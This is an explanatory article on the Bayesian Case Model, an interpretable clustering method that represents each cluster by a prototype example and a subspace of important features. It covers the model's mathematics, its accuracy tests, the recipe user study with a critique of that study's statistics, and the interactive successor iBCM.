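# The Bayesian Case Model: Explaining Clusters by Typical Examples and Their Important Features

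## The problem the model was built to solve

The Bayesian Case Model (BCM) is a statistical method for clustering, the task of sorting data into groups that nobody has labelled in advance. Been Kim, Cynthia Rudin and Julie Shah, all then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), presented it in December 2014 at NIPS, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. Many clustering methods leave the user to work out what the members of a group have in common. BCM helps by giving each group a prototype, which is the real data point that best represents the group, and a subspace, which is the set of features that make the prototype typical.

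Kim, Rudin and Shah (2015), in *The Bayesian Case Model*, applied the method to recipes from the Computer Cooking Contest, each represented by its list of ingredients. The prototype of the chili cluster was an actual entry called "Generic Chili Recipe", and its subspace was beer, chili powder and tomato. They note that beer is a typical chili ingredient. The recipe also contains oil, garlic, meat, onion, cumin, salt and pepper, according to a fuller table in an earlier report on the same work, *Latent Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2014). The user therefore sees a complete recipe and learns which three of its ten ingredients to look at. These ingredients need not be unique to the cluster, since tomato also appears in the pasta cluster's prototype, "Herbs and Tomato in Pasta".

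The design joins two older traditions, one that explains by example and one that finds groups without help.

### Reasoning from past cases

Case-based reasoning means solving a new problem by finding a similar past one and adapting what worked. In *Case-Based Reasoning*, an overview of the field, Aamodt and Plaza (1994) give the example of a physician whose patient reminds him or her of one from two weeks earlier. The important symptoms match, so the physician reuses the earlier diagnosis and treatment. Aamodt and Plaza add that the similarity should be in the symptoms rather than in something like hair colour. This is also the idea behind BCM's subspace. Kim and colleagues make the same point by noting that someone who shares our taste in horror films is a good guide to them, even if we disagree about cartoons.

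*Retrieval, reuse, revision, and retention in case-based reasoning* describes case-based reasoning as a cycle of four steps: retrieve a similar case, reuse its solution, revise the solution where it does not fit, and retain the result for next time. Janet Kolodner built perhaps the first such program, CYRUS, at Yale in the early 1980s to answer questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State.

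Much of the appeal came from psychology. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 firefighters with an average of 23 years' experience, each about a non-routine incident, and examined 156 points at which the officer in command could have chosen differently. In over 80% of them, the commander recognised the situation as typical of a standard prototype and took the action that went with it. Fewer than 12% showed any evidence that the commander had compared two or more options side by side. People can misremember or misdescribe their own thinking, but the interviewers probed first for deliberate, rule-based choice and looked for another description only when they could not get that one, which made the procedure less likely to produce their eventual finding.

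Shah had this research in mind. In MIT News' *Computers that teach by example*, she describes the aim as a machine learning technique that supports "recognition-primed decision-making", Klein and colleagues' name for the pattern, and she mentions fire crews. But a commander's prototypes come from two decades of fighting fires, whereas BCM's user gets a case from somebody else's data. The fire study doesn't show whether such a case works as well as a prototype drawn from the user's own experience.

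Kim and colleagues also cite a 2003 study by Pádraig Cunningham and others. People in the study had more confidence in a computer's solution when it came with an example case than when it came alone or with a rule, though this doesn't necessarily mean they understood the solution better.

Case-based reasoning needs solved cases, which raw data doesn't provide. A physician's memory of past cases is useful because it includes the diagnoses. Kim and colleagues object that the approach does not learn the structure of unlabelled data and may not scale to data with very many features. They add that some case-based systems require experts to build the explanatory model by hand, and that users have to work harder as the measure of similarity grows more complicated. Nedović (2013), in *Learning recipe ingredient space using generative probabilistic models*, rejects case-based methods in cooking software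 for much the same reason, because they mostly rely on expert knowledge and impose a structure on the recipes, whereas he wanted to discover one.

BCM takes the form of its answer from case-based reasoning, giving an example together with the features that matter in it, but it keeps less of that tradition than its name suggests. Aamodt and Plaza use "case-based reasoning" as a broad label, but in the narrower sense they reserve it for systems that hold richly organised cases and can adapt an old solution to a new problem. They do not consider a plain list of feature values with a class attached to be a typical case. BCM's recipes are plain lists of feature values without a class, and the method has no solutions to adapt.

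### Clusters as tables of probabilities

The other tradition is the mixture model, which assumes that one or more hidden clusters produced each observation and infers plausible clusters from the data. BCM's best-known relative in this tradition is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan introduced in 2003. It became one of the most popular ways of finding topics in text. *Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA) and Topic modeling* (2017) describes a document as a mixture of topics, and a topic as a set of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary.

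For recipes, read "ingredient" for "word". LDA assumes that every ingredient in a recipe results from two draws: first a topic, according to that recipe's own mix of topics, and then an ingredient, according to the topic's table of probabilities. Fitting the model means looking for the tables and the mixes under which the real recipes would be likely. With invented figures, two of the tables might look like this:

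| Ingredient | Topic A | Topic B |
|---|---|---|
| Salt | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Onion | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Tomato | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Chili powder | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Butter | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Flour | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Chocolate | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| All other ingredients | 0.54 | 0.50 |

A person has to name the topics by looking at the largest numbers in each column, such as "chili" for topic A and "brownies" for topic B. That is easy here, but over half of topic A's probability lies in the bottom row, which in a real data set would cover many ingredients. Nedović's collection had more than 56,000 recipes and 381 distinct ingredients, so each topic has 381 probabilities. Kim and colleagues argue that even users with technical training in machine learning may struggle to read such output when a cluster spreads over many features.

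The usual remedy is to show only the most likely entries. *A Big Data Approach to Computational Creativity* (2013), a paper on software that invents recipes, includes several such lists from LDA. One topic is given as lemon juice, salt, cooking spray, green onions, sour cream, canola oil, Dijon mustard, radishes, pita and black olives, and it is hard to tell what the topic is. Another list opens with butter and margarine. Both can rank high in a topic even though few recipes use them together, since cooks tend to choose one or the other. LDA topics do not have to be dishes. The paper treats them as sets of ingredients that either go well together or can replace one another, and a single recipe may draw on several topics. The problem arises when someone takes such a list as a description of a typical member.

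An example from MIT News shows the problem with describing a group by the most common value of each feature. In a version with made-up figures, 100 voters include 45 registered Democrats, 40 registered Republicans and 15 people registered with neither party. In the last primary, 38 of the Republicans voted in their own party's contest, 25 people voted in the Democratic one and 37 stayed at home. The most common registration is Democrat and the most common primary vote is Republican, so the "typical" voter is a registered Democrat who voted in the Republican primary, although none of the 100 voters did that.

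This happens because LDA draws each feature independently once the topic is chosen. Kim and colleagues call this independence assumption very strong and possibly "crippling" in important applications. They give the example of a face with eyes and a nose that could not physically belong to one person. A prototype avoids this problem because it is a real example from the data. However, a user cannot learn from a single chili recipe how many of the other chilis contain beer, which a table of probabilities would show, and any real recipe has quirks. One purpose of the subspace is to keep users from treating those quirks as important to the cluster.

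The paper compares the two formats in a small demonstration, running LDA and BCM on 240 generated cartoon faces that differed in features such as colour, shape and eyes. The methods agreed on the two most important features of every cluster. Describing a cluster from LDA requires a probability distribution for each feature, while BCM can describe one with a single green square face and a note that colour and shape matter. The faces were generated from BCM's own assumptions about how data arise, so the demonstration shows the difference in format but doesn't test which method does better.

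### Why a short list is not enough

One could also try to fix the probability tables by shortening them, as sparse topic models do by allowing each topic only a few words. Much of the work on interpretable models, meaning models whose workings a person can follow, takes the same approach. Kim and colleagues divide that work into three families to show where their own method fits.

Sparse linear models add up a small number of weighted features and ignore the rest. Decision trees and rule lists split the data using a series of tests, such as whether a recipe contains flour and, if so, whether it contains chocolate. Prototype- or case-based models compare a new item with known ones. The simplest, nearest neighbours, labels an item according to the stored examples it most resembles. BCM is meant to be a model of this last kind, but unlike most of them, it learns from unlabelled data.

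*The Bayesian Case Model* draws on a 2014 position paper by Alex Freitas about comprehensible classifiers to argue that the number of features is often not a good or complete measure of how interpretable a model is. A May 2014 report by the same researchers made the stronger claim that this number is independent of what the model or the data contain. For example, "salt, oil, pepper" and "beer, chili powder, tomato" both have three items, but only the second suggests a particular dish. BCM still pursues sparsity, since a subspace that marked every ingredient would be useless, but it also uses a typical example to help explain each cluster.

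One of the paper's reviewers objected that classifiers with l1 regularisation had largely absorbed the older attempts at interpretable models, and that they let the user trade accuracy against interpretability by adjusting one parameter. This regularisation penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which drives many weights to zero. The authors replied that such methods handle only linear problems. That is too strong, because nonlinear models can use the same penalty. Their better point is about content, which no setting of the parameter addresses.

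### Origin, names and a dispute over novelty

BCM came out of Kim's doctoral work in MIT's Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics, under Shah's supervision. Rudin, a statistician at MIT's Sloan School of Management, co-authored the paper and sat on the thesis committee. In the acknowledgements of the thesis, *Interactive and Interpretable Machine Learning Models for Human Machine Collaboration* (2015), Kim recalls that Rudin's machine learning course was the first she took in the programme, and credits Rudin's interest in models that practitioners can use. The thesis begins with a different problem, inferring the plan that an emergency response team has agreed on from its members' conversation. This helps to explain why the BCM paper mentions fire crews, although the model was tested on recipes.

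The model first appeared as the Latent Case Model in an MIT technical report of 26 May 2014, and the conference's reviewers also knew it by that name. It became the Bayesian Case Model in the December 2014 paper. Its authors put an open copy of the paper online the following year.

The reviewers disagreed about how new the model was. On NIPS's review page for *The Bayesian Case Model*, one called the method "elegant" and said it stood out among the many models resembling LDA. A second gave it a weak accept and asked what the field gains from another variant of LDA. This reviewer said the base model was already known and the way it estimates the unknowns was not new. The third, who had raised the point about l1 regularisation, thought the attempt to make clusters interpretable was novel and unusual but found the case for it unconvincing.

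Kim, Rudin and Shah replied that BCM is not a variant of LDA. Both start from a mixture model, they wrote, but that choice is not central to BCM. They said their contribution was the representation, which uses a prototype and a subspace instead of LDA's weighted distribution over words. They also said they were the first to use this idea from case-based reasoning in a method that learns from unlabelled data.

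The second reviewer was right about the model's mechanics. The paper says that its estimation procedure follows the standard one for LDA. It also acknowledges that a specially constrained LDA, with equal weight on a few chosen features and each feature centred on one value, could describe a cluster about as compactly. That model would still lack a whole example to represent the cluster, so the claim to novelty rests mainly on the prototype.

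The first reviewer noted that one could more simply run ordinary LDA and then show the user the recipe that best fits each topic, which the reviewer called a common heuristic. This also produces a real recipe, but it picks the example after the clustering is finished. BCM learns prototypes, subspaces and clusters together, so the search for a good example can change the clusters themselves. The paper's experiments never compare the two methods, so it is unclear whether BCM gives users better examples than the heuristic would.

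## How the model finds prototypes and important features

Like LDA, BCM assumes that a series of random choices produced the data, and it infers those choices from the data. This assumed process determines what makes a prototype good or a feature important in BCM, though it isn't a realistic account of how people create recipes or handwriting.

### The imagined process

The data consist of $N$ observations with $P$ features each, and $x_{ij}$ is the value of feature $j$ in observation $i$. In one data set that Kim and colleagues used to test the model, each observation is a 16-by-16 image of a handwritten digit, and its 256 features are the pixels, each with one of seven brightness levels. The user chooses the number of clusters, $S$, in advance.

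The process creates the clusters first. For each cluster $s$ it goes through four steps:

1. Draw the prototype $p_s$ uniformly from the data, so that all $N$ observations have the same chance. Its value for feature $j$ is $p_{sj}$.
2. For each feature, set an indicator $\omega_{sj}$ to 1 with probability $q$ and to 0 otherwise, which statisticians call a Bernoulli draw. The features with a 1 are the important ones and make up the subspace.
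3. Give every possible value $v$ of the feature a weight:

$$g_{sj}(v)=\begin{cases}\lambda(1+c) & \text{if } \omega_{sj}=1 \text{ and } v=p_{sj}\\ \lambda & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

4. Draw the cluster's probabilities for the feature's values, $\phi_{sj}$, from a Dirichlet distribution with these weights. A Dirichlet distribution produces lists of probabilities that add up to one. On average they are proportional to the weights, and larger weights keep each draw closer to that average.

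Next, the process generates the observations. For each observation $i$, it draws mixing weights over the clusters, $\pi_i$, from another Dirichlet distribution whose parameters all equal $\alpha$. Then, for each feature $j$, it uses $\pi_i$ to pick a cluster, $z_{ij}$, and draws the value $x_{ij}$ from that cluster's probabilities for the feature. An image can therefore take some of its pixels from one cluster and the rest from another.

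Like LDA, BCM has a table of probabilities for every cluster. The prototype and subspace shift those probabilities towards the prototype's values. If $c$ were zero, this shift would disappear, and every candidate prototype would be equally probable.

Kim and colleagues describe the larger weight as $\lambda + c$ in their prose, but the correct value is $\lambda(1+c)$, as in their formula. The two agree when $\lambda$ is 1, the value used in the published tests. When $\lambda$ is 2, the value they list in the May 2014 report, the formula gives a weight of 102, while the prose version gives 52.

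### What the settings do

The user has five numbers to choose. Kim and colleagues used these values for their cartoon faces and for the two data sets in their accuracy tests:

| Setting | What it controls | Faces | Digits | Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $S$ | Number of clusters | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| $q$ | Chance that a feature is important, before seeing the data | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| $\lambda$ | Starting weight of every value | 1 | 1 | 1 |
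| $c$ | Extra weight on the prototype's value | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| $\alpha$ | How readily an observation mixes clusters | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

For a pixel with seven possible levels, these settings give the prototype's level a weight of 51 if the pixel is important, and each of the other six levels a weight of 1. The expected probability of the prototype's level is then 51/57, or about 0.89. If the pixel is unimportant, all seven levels have the same weight, so the expected probability is 1/7, or about 0.14. Changing $\lambda$ would not change either average, only how much data it takes to shift the cluster's probabilities away from them.

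Setting $\alpha$ to 1 makes every mix of clusters equally likely in advance, which Kim and colleagues call the natural choice. For the accuracy tests, they set it to 0.01 so that a single prototype would account for nearly all of each observation.

The value of $q$ is more surprising. At 0.8, the model expects about 205 of an image's 256 pixels to be important before it has seen any data, which is a lot for a method that is supposed to pick out a few features. Users who want shorter subspaces can lower $q$. (In iBCM, the interactive successor, $q$ varies by cluster and feature so that it can absorb a user's feedback.)

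### Working backwards

Kim and colleagues fit the model with collapsed Gibbs sampling. Gibbs sampling redraws each unknown quantity in turn, given the current values of all the others, and repeats this many times. The collapsed version first averages over every possible $\phi$ and $\pi$ mathematically, so it redraws only the assignments $z$, the indicators $\omega$ and the prototypes $p$. The procedure is adapted from one that Griffiths and Steyvers developed for LDA in *Finding scientific topics* (2004).

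Two sets of counts are enough to redraw an assignment. Let $n_{is}$ be the number of observation $i$'s other features that are currently in cluster $s$. Let $m_{sj}(v)$ be the number of observations whose feature $j$ is in cluster $s$ and has the value $v$, leaving out the entry that is about to change. Then

$$P(z_{ij}=s)\;\propto\;(\alpha+n_{is})\times\frac{g_{sj}(x_{ij})+m_{sj}(x_{ij})}{\sum_v\left[g_{sj}(v)+m_{sj}(v)\right]}$$

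The first factor favours clusters that already hold much of the same observation. The second favours clusters where this value is common, or where the prototype has it and the feature is important. A prototype can therefore reshape its cluster by attracting entries that match it on the important features.

The sum in the paper's denominator runs over clusters, but it should run over the feature's possible values, as the matching sum does in Griffiths and Steyvers. The first factor also has $\alpha/S$, although the paper's text sets each entry to $\alpha$. Either convention works, but with ten clusters, using $\alpha$ makes the prior ten times as strong.

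The update for an indicator compares two explanations of the values that the cluster holds for a feature:

$$P(\omega_{sj}=1)\propto q\,\frac{B(g^{1}_{sj}+m_{sj})}{B(g^{1}_{sj})}\qquad P(\omega_{sj}=0)\propto (1-q)\,\frac{B(g^{0}_{sj}+m_{sj})}{B(g^{0}_{sj})}$$

Here $g^1$ and $g^0$ are the weights when the feature is marked important and unimportant, respectively, and $m_{sj}$ now counts every entry. $B$ is the multivariate beta function, and each fraction is the probability of the observed sequence of values under the corresponding weights.

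The paper prints the second case without brackets around $1-q$, so it reads as 1 minus the product of $q$ and the fraction. Since the fractions are usually tiny, that expression would be close to 1 and far larger than the first case. A pixel on which nine of ten images agreed with the prototype would be marked important less than 0.5% of the time. The paper shows subspaces full of such pixels, so the program presumably used the right formula.

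### When a feature counts as important

Suppose a cluster holds ten entries for one pixel, and nine have the same level as the prototype. To find the probability of those ten values, take them one at a time. Each value's probability is its current weight divided by the total weight, and after each sighting its weight goes up by one. If the pixel is important, this gives

$$\frac{51\times52\times\cdots\times59\times1}{57\times58\times\cdots\times66}\approx0.0060$$

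and if it is unimportant,

$$\frac{1\times2\times\cdots\times9\times1}{7\times8\times\cdots\times16}\approx0.0000125$$

The evidence favours "important" by about 477 to 1. With $q$ at 0.8, the prior odds are 4 to 1, which raises the posterior odds to about 1,900 to 1. Even with $q$ at 0.1, they would be about 53 to 1, so the value of $q$ hardly affects the conclusion for a pixel like this.

The value of $q$ matters much more when the entries disagree. If five match the prototype and the other five each take a different level, the ratio is about 0.13, which is evidence against importance. But with $q$ at 0.8, the probability of "important" is still about 0.35, so roughly one draw in three would put the pixel in the subspace. The probability would be about 0.12 with $q$ at 0.5 and about 0.01 with $q$ at 0.1.

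The calculation uses only the cluster's own entries. A feature counts as important when the members agree with the prototype on it, whether or not it sets them apart from other clusters. Other clusters affect the result only indirectly, by competing for entries when the sampler redraws $z$. This helps to explain why, as Kim and colleagues report, the early subspaces for the digit images picked out pixels near the edges, where almost all digits are blank. Later subspaces were more informative and often marked places without writing. For example, a blank area on the left of a 7 distinguishes it from a 9, which would have part of its loop there.

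Three accounts differ on whether BCM separates the digits 3 and 5. In the conference paper, Kim and colleagues write that it learned to do so. In her thesis, the latest of the three, Kim describes the same row of the same figure as a single cluster containing both digits. According to the May 2014 report, the two usually share a cluster because so many of their pixels match, and treating an image as a flat list of pixels makes the problem worse.

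### How the prototype is chosen

Kim and colleagues write that they sample the prototypes too. Neither the paper nor the thesis gives the formula, but it follows from the rest of the model. Every observation has the same prior probability of being the prototype, so the chance of choosing observation $i$ is proportional to how probable the cluster's entries would be if $i$ were the prototype. That probability is a product of the same beta-function fractions, one for each feature.

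Most of the product cancels. For an unimportant feature, every value has weight $\lambda$ whichever observation is the prototype, so the fraction is the same for all candidates. For an important feature, the candidates differ only in which value gets the larger weight. After removing everything they have in common, what remains is

$$P(p_s=i)\;\propto\;\prod_{j:\,\omega_{sj}=1}\frac{\Gamma\big(\lambda(1+c)+m_{sj}(x_{ij})\big)}{\Gamma\big(\lambda+m_{sj}(x_{ij})\big)}$$

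where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. Each fraction grows with $m_{sj}(x_{ij})$, the number of entries in the cluster that share the candidate's value. A good prototype is therefore one that has the cluster's common values on the important features. The preference is very strong. In the example with nine matching entries and one odd one, a candidate with the common level gets about 250 million times the weight of a candidate with the odd level, if they are otherwise equal.

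Under this formula, observations that agree on every important feature also tie exactly, however much they differ elsewhere. Kim and colleagues mention that ties can happen and are broken arbitrarily, but don't discuss how common they might be. With beer, chili powder and tomato as the subspace, any recipe with the same values for those three features would do as well as "Generic Chili Recipe". The prototype includes garlic and cumin because that recipe happened to be chosen. Those ingredients may well be typical of chili, but this step doesn't check that.

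This creates a trade-off that the paper doesn't make explicit. A larger subspace leaves less of the prototype to chance, so the whole example is more representative, but the subspace is harder to read and gives the reader less help in knowing where to look. The prototype doesn't have to belong to the cluster it represents, because any of the $N$ observations can be chosen and the formula uses only their feature values.

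### The accuracy tests

Kim and colleagues wanted to show that adding prototypes and subspaces did not make the clusters less accurate. They used two standard labeled data sets, Handwritten Digit and 20 Newsgroups (posts from online discussion groups). They sampled 10 to 70 images of each digit, for a total of 100 to 700, and 100 to 450 documents from each newsgroup class, for a total of 400 to 1,800. The newsgroup test therefore apparently used only four classes. They ran BCM for 1,000 iterations.

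The researchers then gave the cluster output to a support vector machine, a classifier trained on labelled examples. Its accuracy indicates how much information about the true labels the clusters retained. They repeated the test with LDA and found that BCM's output gave equal or higher accuracy. They attribute this partly to prototypes capturing links between features.

The paper gives figures for only part of this comparison. BCM reached 0.77 ± 0.03 on the digits with 70 samples of each, and LDA reached 0.76 ± 0.017 on the full digit set. The two models worked on different collections, so the gap reflects the data as well as the method and doesn't establish that BCM matches LDA with less data. The difference of 0.01 is also smaller than either margin. The paper's graph is fairer evidence because it compares the models at the same sample sizes. On the full newsgroup collection, LDA reached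 0.68 ± 0.01, which agrees with earlier work and suggests that the baseline was running properly. The paper gives no BCM result on either full set.

One reviewer found the use of the support vector machine "really unclear" and asked whether it was classifying held-out data. Kim and colleagues offered to describe the procedure in full. In the published paper, they call the result test accuracy but don't explain how they divided the data.

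They also measured BCM without the classifier, by giving every observation the label of its prototype. Kim puts the result on the digits at about 70%. The 10% expected from guessing is probably the wrong baseline, because the paper says both models started with half of the labels incorrect, which suggests that the other half were correct. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, those correct labels could persist. If all of an image's pixels are in one cluster, the first factor in the update for $z$ favours keeping a pixel there by about 25,000 to 1 over moving it to a cluster that has none of them. The pixel's own value would have to outweigh that. LDA had the same start, so this weakens the claim that BCM found the digits unaided more than it weakens the comparison between the methods.

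Finally, Kim and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 25, $c$ from 25 to 125, and $q$ from 0.1 to 0.8 on the digits, and concluded that accuracy was not very sensitive to any of these settings. These checks don't show whether the explanations stayed the same. A change in $q$ could add many features to a subspace without affecting the classifier.

### Doubts about convergence and scale

On the newsgroups data, the accuracy of the prototypes' labels kept jumping from one iteration to the next. A reviewer asked why the model converged so poorly. Kim and colleagues replied that it had converged, and that Gibbs sampling is meant to keep moving among plausible solutions and will visit each of them. They also pointed out that the peaks of the accuracy curve all had the same height, which suggested that the sampler kept returning to the best solution.

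That is a reasonable reading of the curve, though repeated peaks in one run cannot rule out solutions that the run never reached. The curve's shape may also come from how prototypes are chosen. The measure gives a whole cluster its prototype's label, so accuracy can jump when the prototype changes to a tied document from another class, even if the cluster stays the same. The paper doesn't separate the two effects.

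Either way, a user has to choose which iteration to look at. Finding the highest point on the curve requires labels, and people use clustering because they lack them. Averaging over iterations doesn't solve this, because the same number can refer to different clusters in different iterations. Griffiths and Steyvers warn that topic 3 in one sample need not resemble topic 3 in another. A user could keep the iteration with the highest probability under the model, but the tests don't show whether it is also the most accurate.

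The same reviewer asked whether anyone had tried the model on a very large data set, and Kim and colleagues didn't answer the question in their reply. Another reviewer doubted that a method could stay both accurate and interpretable on complex problems. The authors agreed that this was an important problem and pointed to the recipe data set, which they called "moderately-sized". The calculation in each pass grows in proportion to the numbers of observations, features and clusters. For 700 digit images, redrawing $z$ once requires computing about 1.8 million weights. A larger data set might also need more passes, and the experiments don't show how many.

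Some other limits come from the model's design. BCM needs features with a fixed list of possible values, so Kim and colleagues had to sort 256 levels of brightness into seven. The basic version treats a pixel one level away from the prototype's as just as different as one six levels away. The researchers suggest giving the extra weight to all values within some distance of the prototype's, but they don't test that version. They also say an extension could learn the number of clusters. In the digit test they set it to ten, but a user with unlabelled data often wouldn't know the number.

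BCM also sets feature importance for a whole cluster, so a feature that matters for one member matters for all of them. *Bayesian Patchworks* (Moghaddass and Rudin, 2018) presents this as a main difference from its later model for medical data, in which the features that matter in a past patient can vary from one new patient to the next. That model can also compare a new patient with any past case in its collection, whereas BCM compares new cases only with its learned prototypes.

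## What the user studies measured and found

Accuracy tests can't show whether prototypes help people understand clusters, so Kim, Rudin and Shah also tested BCM on people. Such tests are still unusual. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) identified human studies in only 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI, or 0.7%. Their search relied on particular phrases in titles and abstracts, so it missed some studies and would have missed the BCM paper. *Position* (2026), which surveys explainability papers but leaves out venues devoted to human-computer interaction, reports user studies in 11% of them.

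### The recipe experiment

Kim and colleagues asked 24 people, with an average age of 27, to sort 16 recipes each. Every question showed the ingredients of a new dish, without its name or instructions, and four to six clusters to choose from. The cluster descriptions came from BCM in eight questions and from LDA in the other eight. Half the participants started with BCM and half with LDA, so that practice would not favour either method.

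In one question, the new dish contained peach, cream cheese, sour cream, egg and flour, among other things. One category's example included powdered sugar, crackers, sour cream, cream cheese, egg and pie filling. The ingredient lists for the other three categories began with vinegar and apple, chili powder and broth, and vinegar and potato. The right answer is presumably the first category, which looks like cheesecake.

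Participants chose correctly 85.9% of the time with BCM and 71.3% of the time with LDA, a difference of 14.6 percentage points. They gave about 27 wrong answers with BCM and 55 with LDA. Random guessing would have been correct between 17% and 25% of the time. MIT News described the participants as "more than 20 percent better" with BCM, which is the relative improvement.

Participants took about 32 seconds per question, with no significant difference between the methods, and they didn't significantly prefer either one. Kim and colleagues infer that participants did not realise they were doing better with BCM. This is a reason to be cautious about the later studies of iBCM, which relied on users' opinions.

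In the BCM questions, participants saw all of the prototype's ingredients but not which of them belonged to the subspace. The experiment therefore tested only the prototype half of BCM's explanation. Kim and colleagues overstated this when they told the reviewers that they had demonstrated measurable benefits from "the prototype and subspace representation". The result doesn't show whether marking beer, chili powder and tomato in a chili recipe would help readers, mislead them or make no difference.

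### Whether the comparison with LDA was fair

One reviewer suspected that participants had seen the prototype's name, such as "fudge brownie", while the LDA questions gave them only a list of ingredients. The reviewer therefore proposed a simpler heuristic as a baseline, showing a typical recipe from each LDA topic. Kim and colleagues replied that they had hidden the names and had told participants they were seeing an "example recipe" in the BCM questions and "typical ingredients" in the LDA questions. They did not respond to the proposed baseline.

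An LDA list can combine ingredients that rarely occur in the same dish, such as butter and margarine. A real recipe avoids this whichever method picks it, so it could help people even with its name hidden. Kim and colleagues also report that BCM and LDA both put every test recipe in the correct cluster. The difference in people's scores therefore probably comes from how the study displayed the clusters, and showing a real recipe from each LDA topic might have helped just as much.

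*Clustering and Visualizing Solution Variation in Massive Programming Classes* (Glassman, 2016), the doctoral thesis of a co-author of iBCM, gives some informal support for this. Glassman ran LDA on 977 distinct solutions to a Python exercise. Because the topics' probabilities were hard to interpret, she compared whole solutions that contained a lot or a little of each topic. One comparison separated concise programs from programs with unnecessary conditional statements. Glassman is an expert reading her own results, so this doesn't show that teachers could do the same. But she also wrote, two years after the recipe experiment, that it was "still not clear" whether LDA or BCM is more interpretable for grouping code.

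Some other choices in the experiment helped LDA. Kim and colleagues reran it from different starting points until they could recognise the expected clusters by eye. They also cut each LDA list to the length of the corresponding prototype, which is simple and looks fair, but they didn't test whether people would do better with a shorter or longer list. Kim and one independent person decided the correct answers, and they agreed on every recipe.

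Another reviewer complained that the paper did not explain why prototypes were easier to interpret than LDA's top ingredients, and the published version still doesn't. A breakdown of the mistakes by dish would have helped, since it could show whether people made them mainly on LDA lists that mixed incompatible ingredients.

### Counting answers instead of people

Kim and colleagues report a chi-square statistic of 12.15 for the difference in accuracy, and give the sample size as 24. The percentages correspond to about 165 correct answers out of 192 with BCM and 137 out of 192 with LDA. If all 384 answers count as independent, the standard formula gives

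$$\chi^2=\frac{384\,(165\times55-137\times27)^2}{192\times192\times302\times82}\approx12.16$$

This is almost exactly the published figure, so the test appears to have treated the answers as if they came from 384 different people, but each participant gave 16 of them. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, describes this as a common error. He found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%.

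The error can make a result look either stronger or weaker than it is. According to *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication* (Jordan, 2018), ignoring the pairing can hide a real effect when each subject receives each treatment once. When each subject receives each treatment several times, as in the recipe experiment, ignoring the repetition can create a false effect. For example, a few people who found the LDA lists especially confusing could have made many of the 55 mistakes.

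The result would lose significance at the usual 5% level only if the chi-square fell below 3.84, which would require the true variance to be more than three times what the test assumed. With eight answers per person for each method, this would take a correlation of about 0.3 between a person's answers with the same method, and none between their answers with different methods. That correlation seems high for right-or-wrong answers about different recipes, so the advantage for prototypes is probably real. A better test would score each participant out of eight for each method and compare the 24 pairs of scores, but the paper doesn't give the individual scores. The averages were about 6.9 with BCM and 5.7 with LDA.

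The choice of recipes creates a similar problem. *Methodological issues when using face prototypes* criticises 21 publications that used a single prototype face to stand for a whole group, such as extraverts. It compares this to asking 200 people to measure the same man and the same woman, which makes the measurements more precise but still covers only two people. Similarly, adding participants to the recipe experiment would not show whether other prototypes work as well. Kim and colleagues don't report how many different prototypes they used, or whether a few dishes produced most of the gap.

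### How users change the clusters in iBCM

In *iBCM*, Kim, Glassman and colleagues (2015) let users correct the model through the same prototypes and subspaces that it displays. In one version, each cluster is a row with its prototype on the left. Every feature of the prototype has a check mark, and the important ones also have a star. Clicking a check mark adds or removes the star, and clicking another member of the cluster lets the user promote it to prototype. The user then chooses "somewhat confident" or "very confident" for each change. The clusters don't change until the user clicks "rerun".

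"Somewhat confident" feedback changes $q$, the prior chance that a feature is important, for that feature in that cluster. The program multiplies the default of 0.8 by a constant greater than 1 and caps the result at 1. It then redraws the feature's indicator, $\omega$, so strong evidence in the data can still outweigh the feedback if $q$ is below 1. Kim and colleagues don't give the constant, although its size matters a lot. A constant of 1.1 would raise the prior odds from 4 to 1 to about 7 to 1. At 1.25 or more, $q$ would reach 1, and no amount of data could make the feature unimportant. The published rule only raises $q$, but users can also mark a feature as unimportant, in which case the program presumably lowers it.

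"Very confident" feedback sets $\omega$ to the user's choice and keeps it there, whatever the data suggest.

Before it resumes sampling, iBCM moves the clusters towards what the user asked for. If the user has marked a feature as important, iBCM puts all entries that share the prototype's value for that feature into the prototype's cluster and assigns the rest at random. Starting from this arrangement makes the user's preferred solution easier to reach but doesn't guarantee it. The sampler always redraws the cluster assignments, but it redraws the feature indicators only after low-confidence feedback. It does not redraw the prototypes, so an example that the user has promoted to prototype apparently remains one.

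Users may give feedback that the data don't support. If the redrawn $\omega$ contradicts low-confidence feedback, the interface displays a message about the conflict and lets the user repeat the feedback with high confidence. Other messages explain the conflict by describing the cluster, for example that most members share a value for feature B but differ on feature A, or that feature C seems more important than the features currently marked. Users can therefore always override the model's choice of important features, but they may get worse clusters as a result.

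### The laboratory study of iBCM

Kim and colleagues tested these controls on 24 people with eight artificial datasets. The items were shapes with a pattern and, in half of the datasets, a colour. Each feature had two possible values, and the number of clusters ranged from two to five. The researchers built every dataset so that several clusterings were equally good by the model's measure.

For each dataset, participants first stated how they wanted to group the items. They then saw a clustering from BCM and rated from 1 to 5 how well it matched their preference. After adjusting it with iBCM until they were satisfied, they rated the match again. Ratings were significantly higher after the adjustment on all eight datasets.

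The study's design made an improvement in ratings likely. BCM had to pick one of several equally good clusterings with no information about which one the participant wanted, so its first attempt would often be a poor match. Participants could then rerun iBCM up to 50 times and stop when they chose. Almost any working set of controls should raise the ratings under these conditions, and the study didn't compare iBCM with another method of adjustment, such as dragging items between groups. It does show that people could get clusters they liked, at least with no more than eight kinds of item. Participants reran iBCM as many as 31 times, which suggests that this wasn't always quick.

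Kim and colleagues say that they wanted "objective measures" of iBCM's performance. They recorded each participant's preferred grouping at the start, so they could have measured performance objectively by counting how many items were in the wrong group before and after the adjustment. They published only the tests on the ratings and did not report the average ratings.

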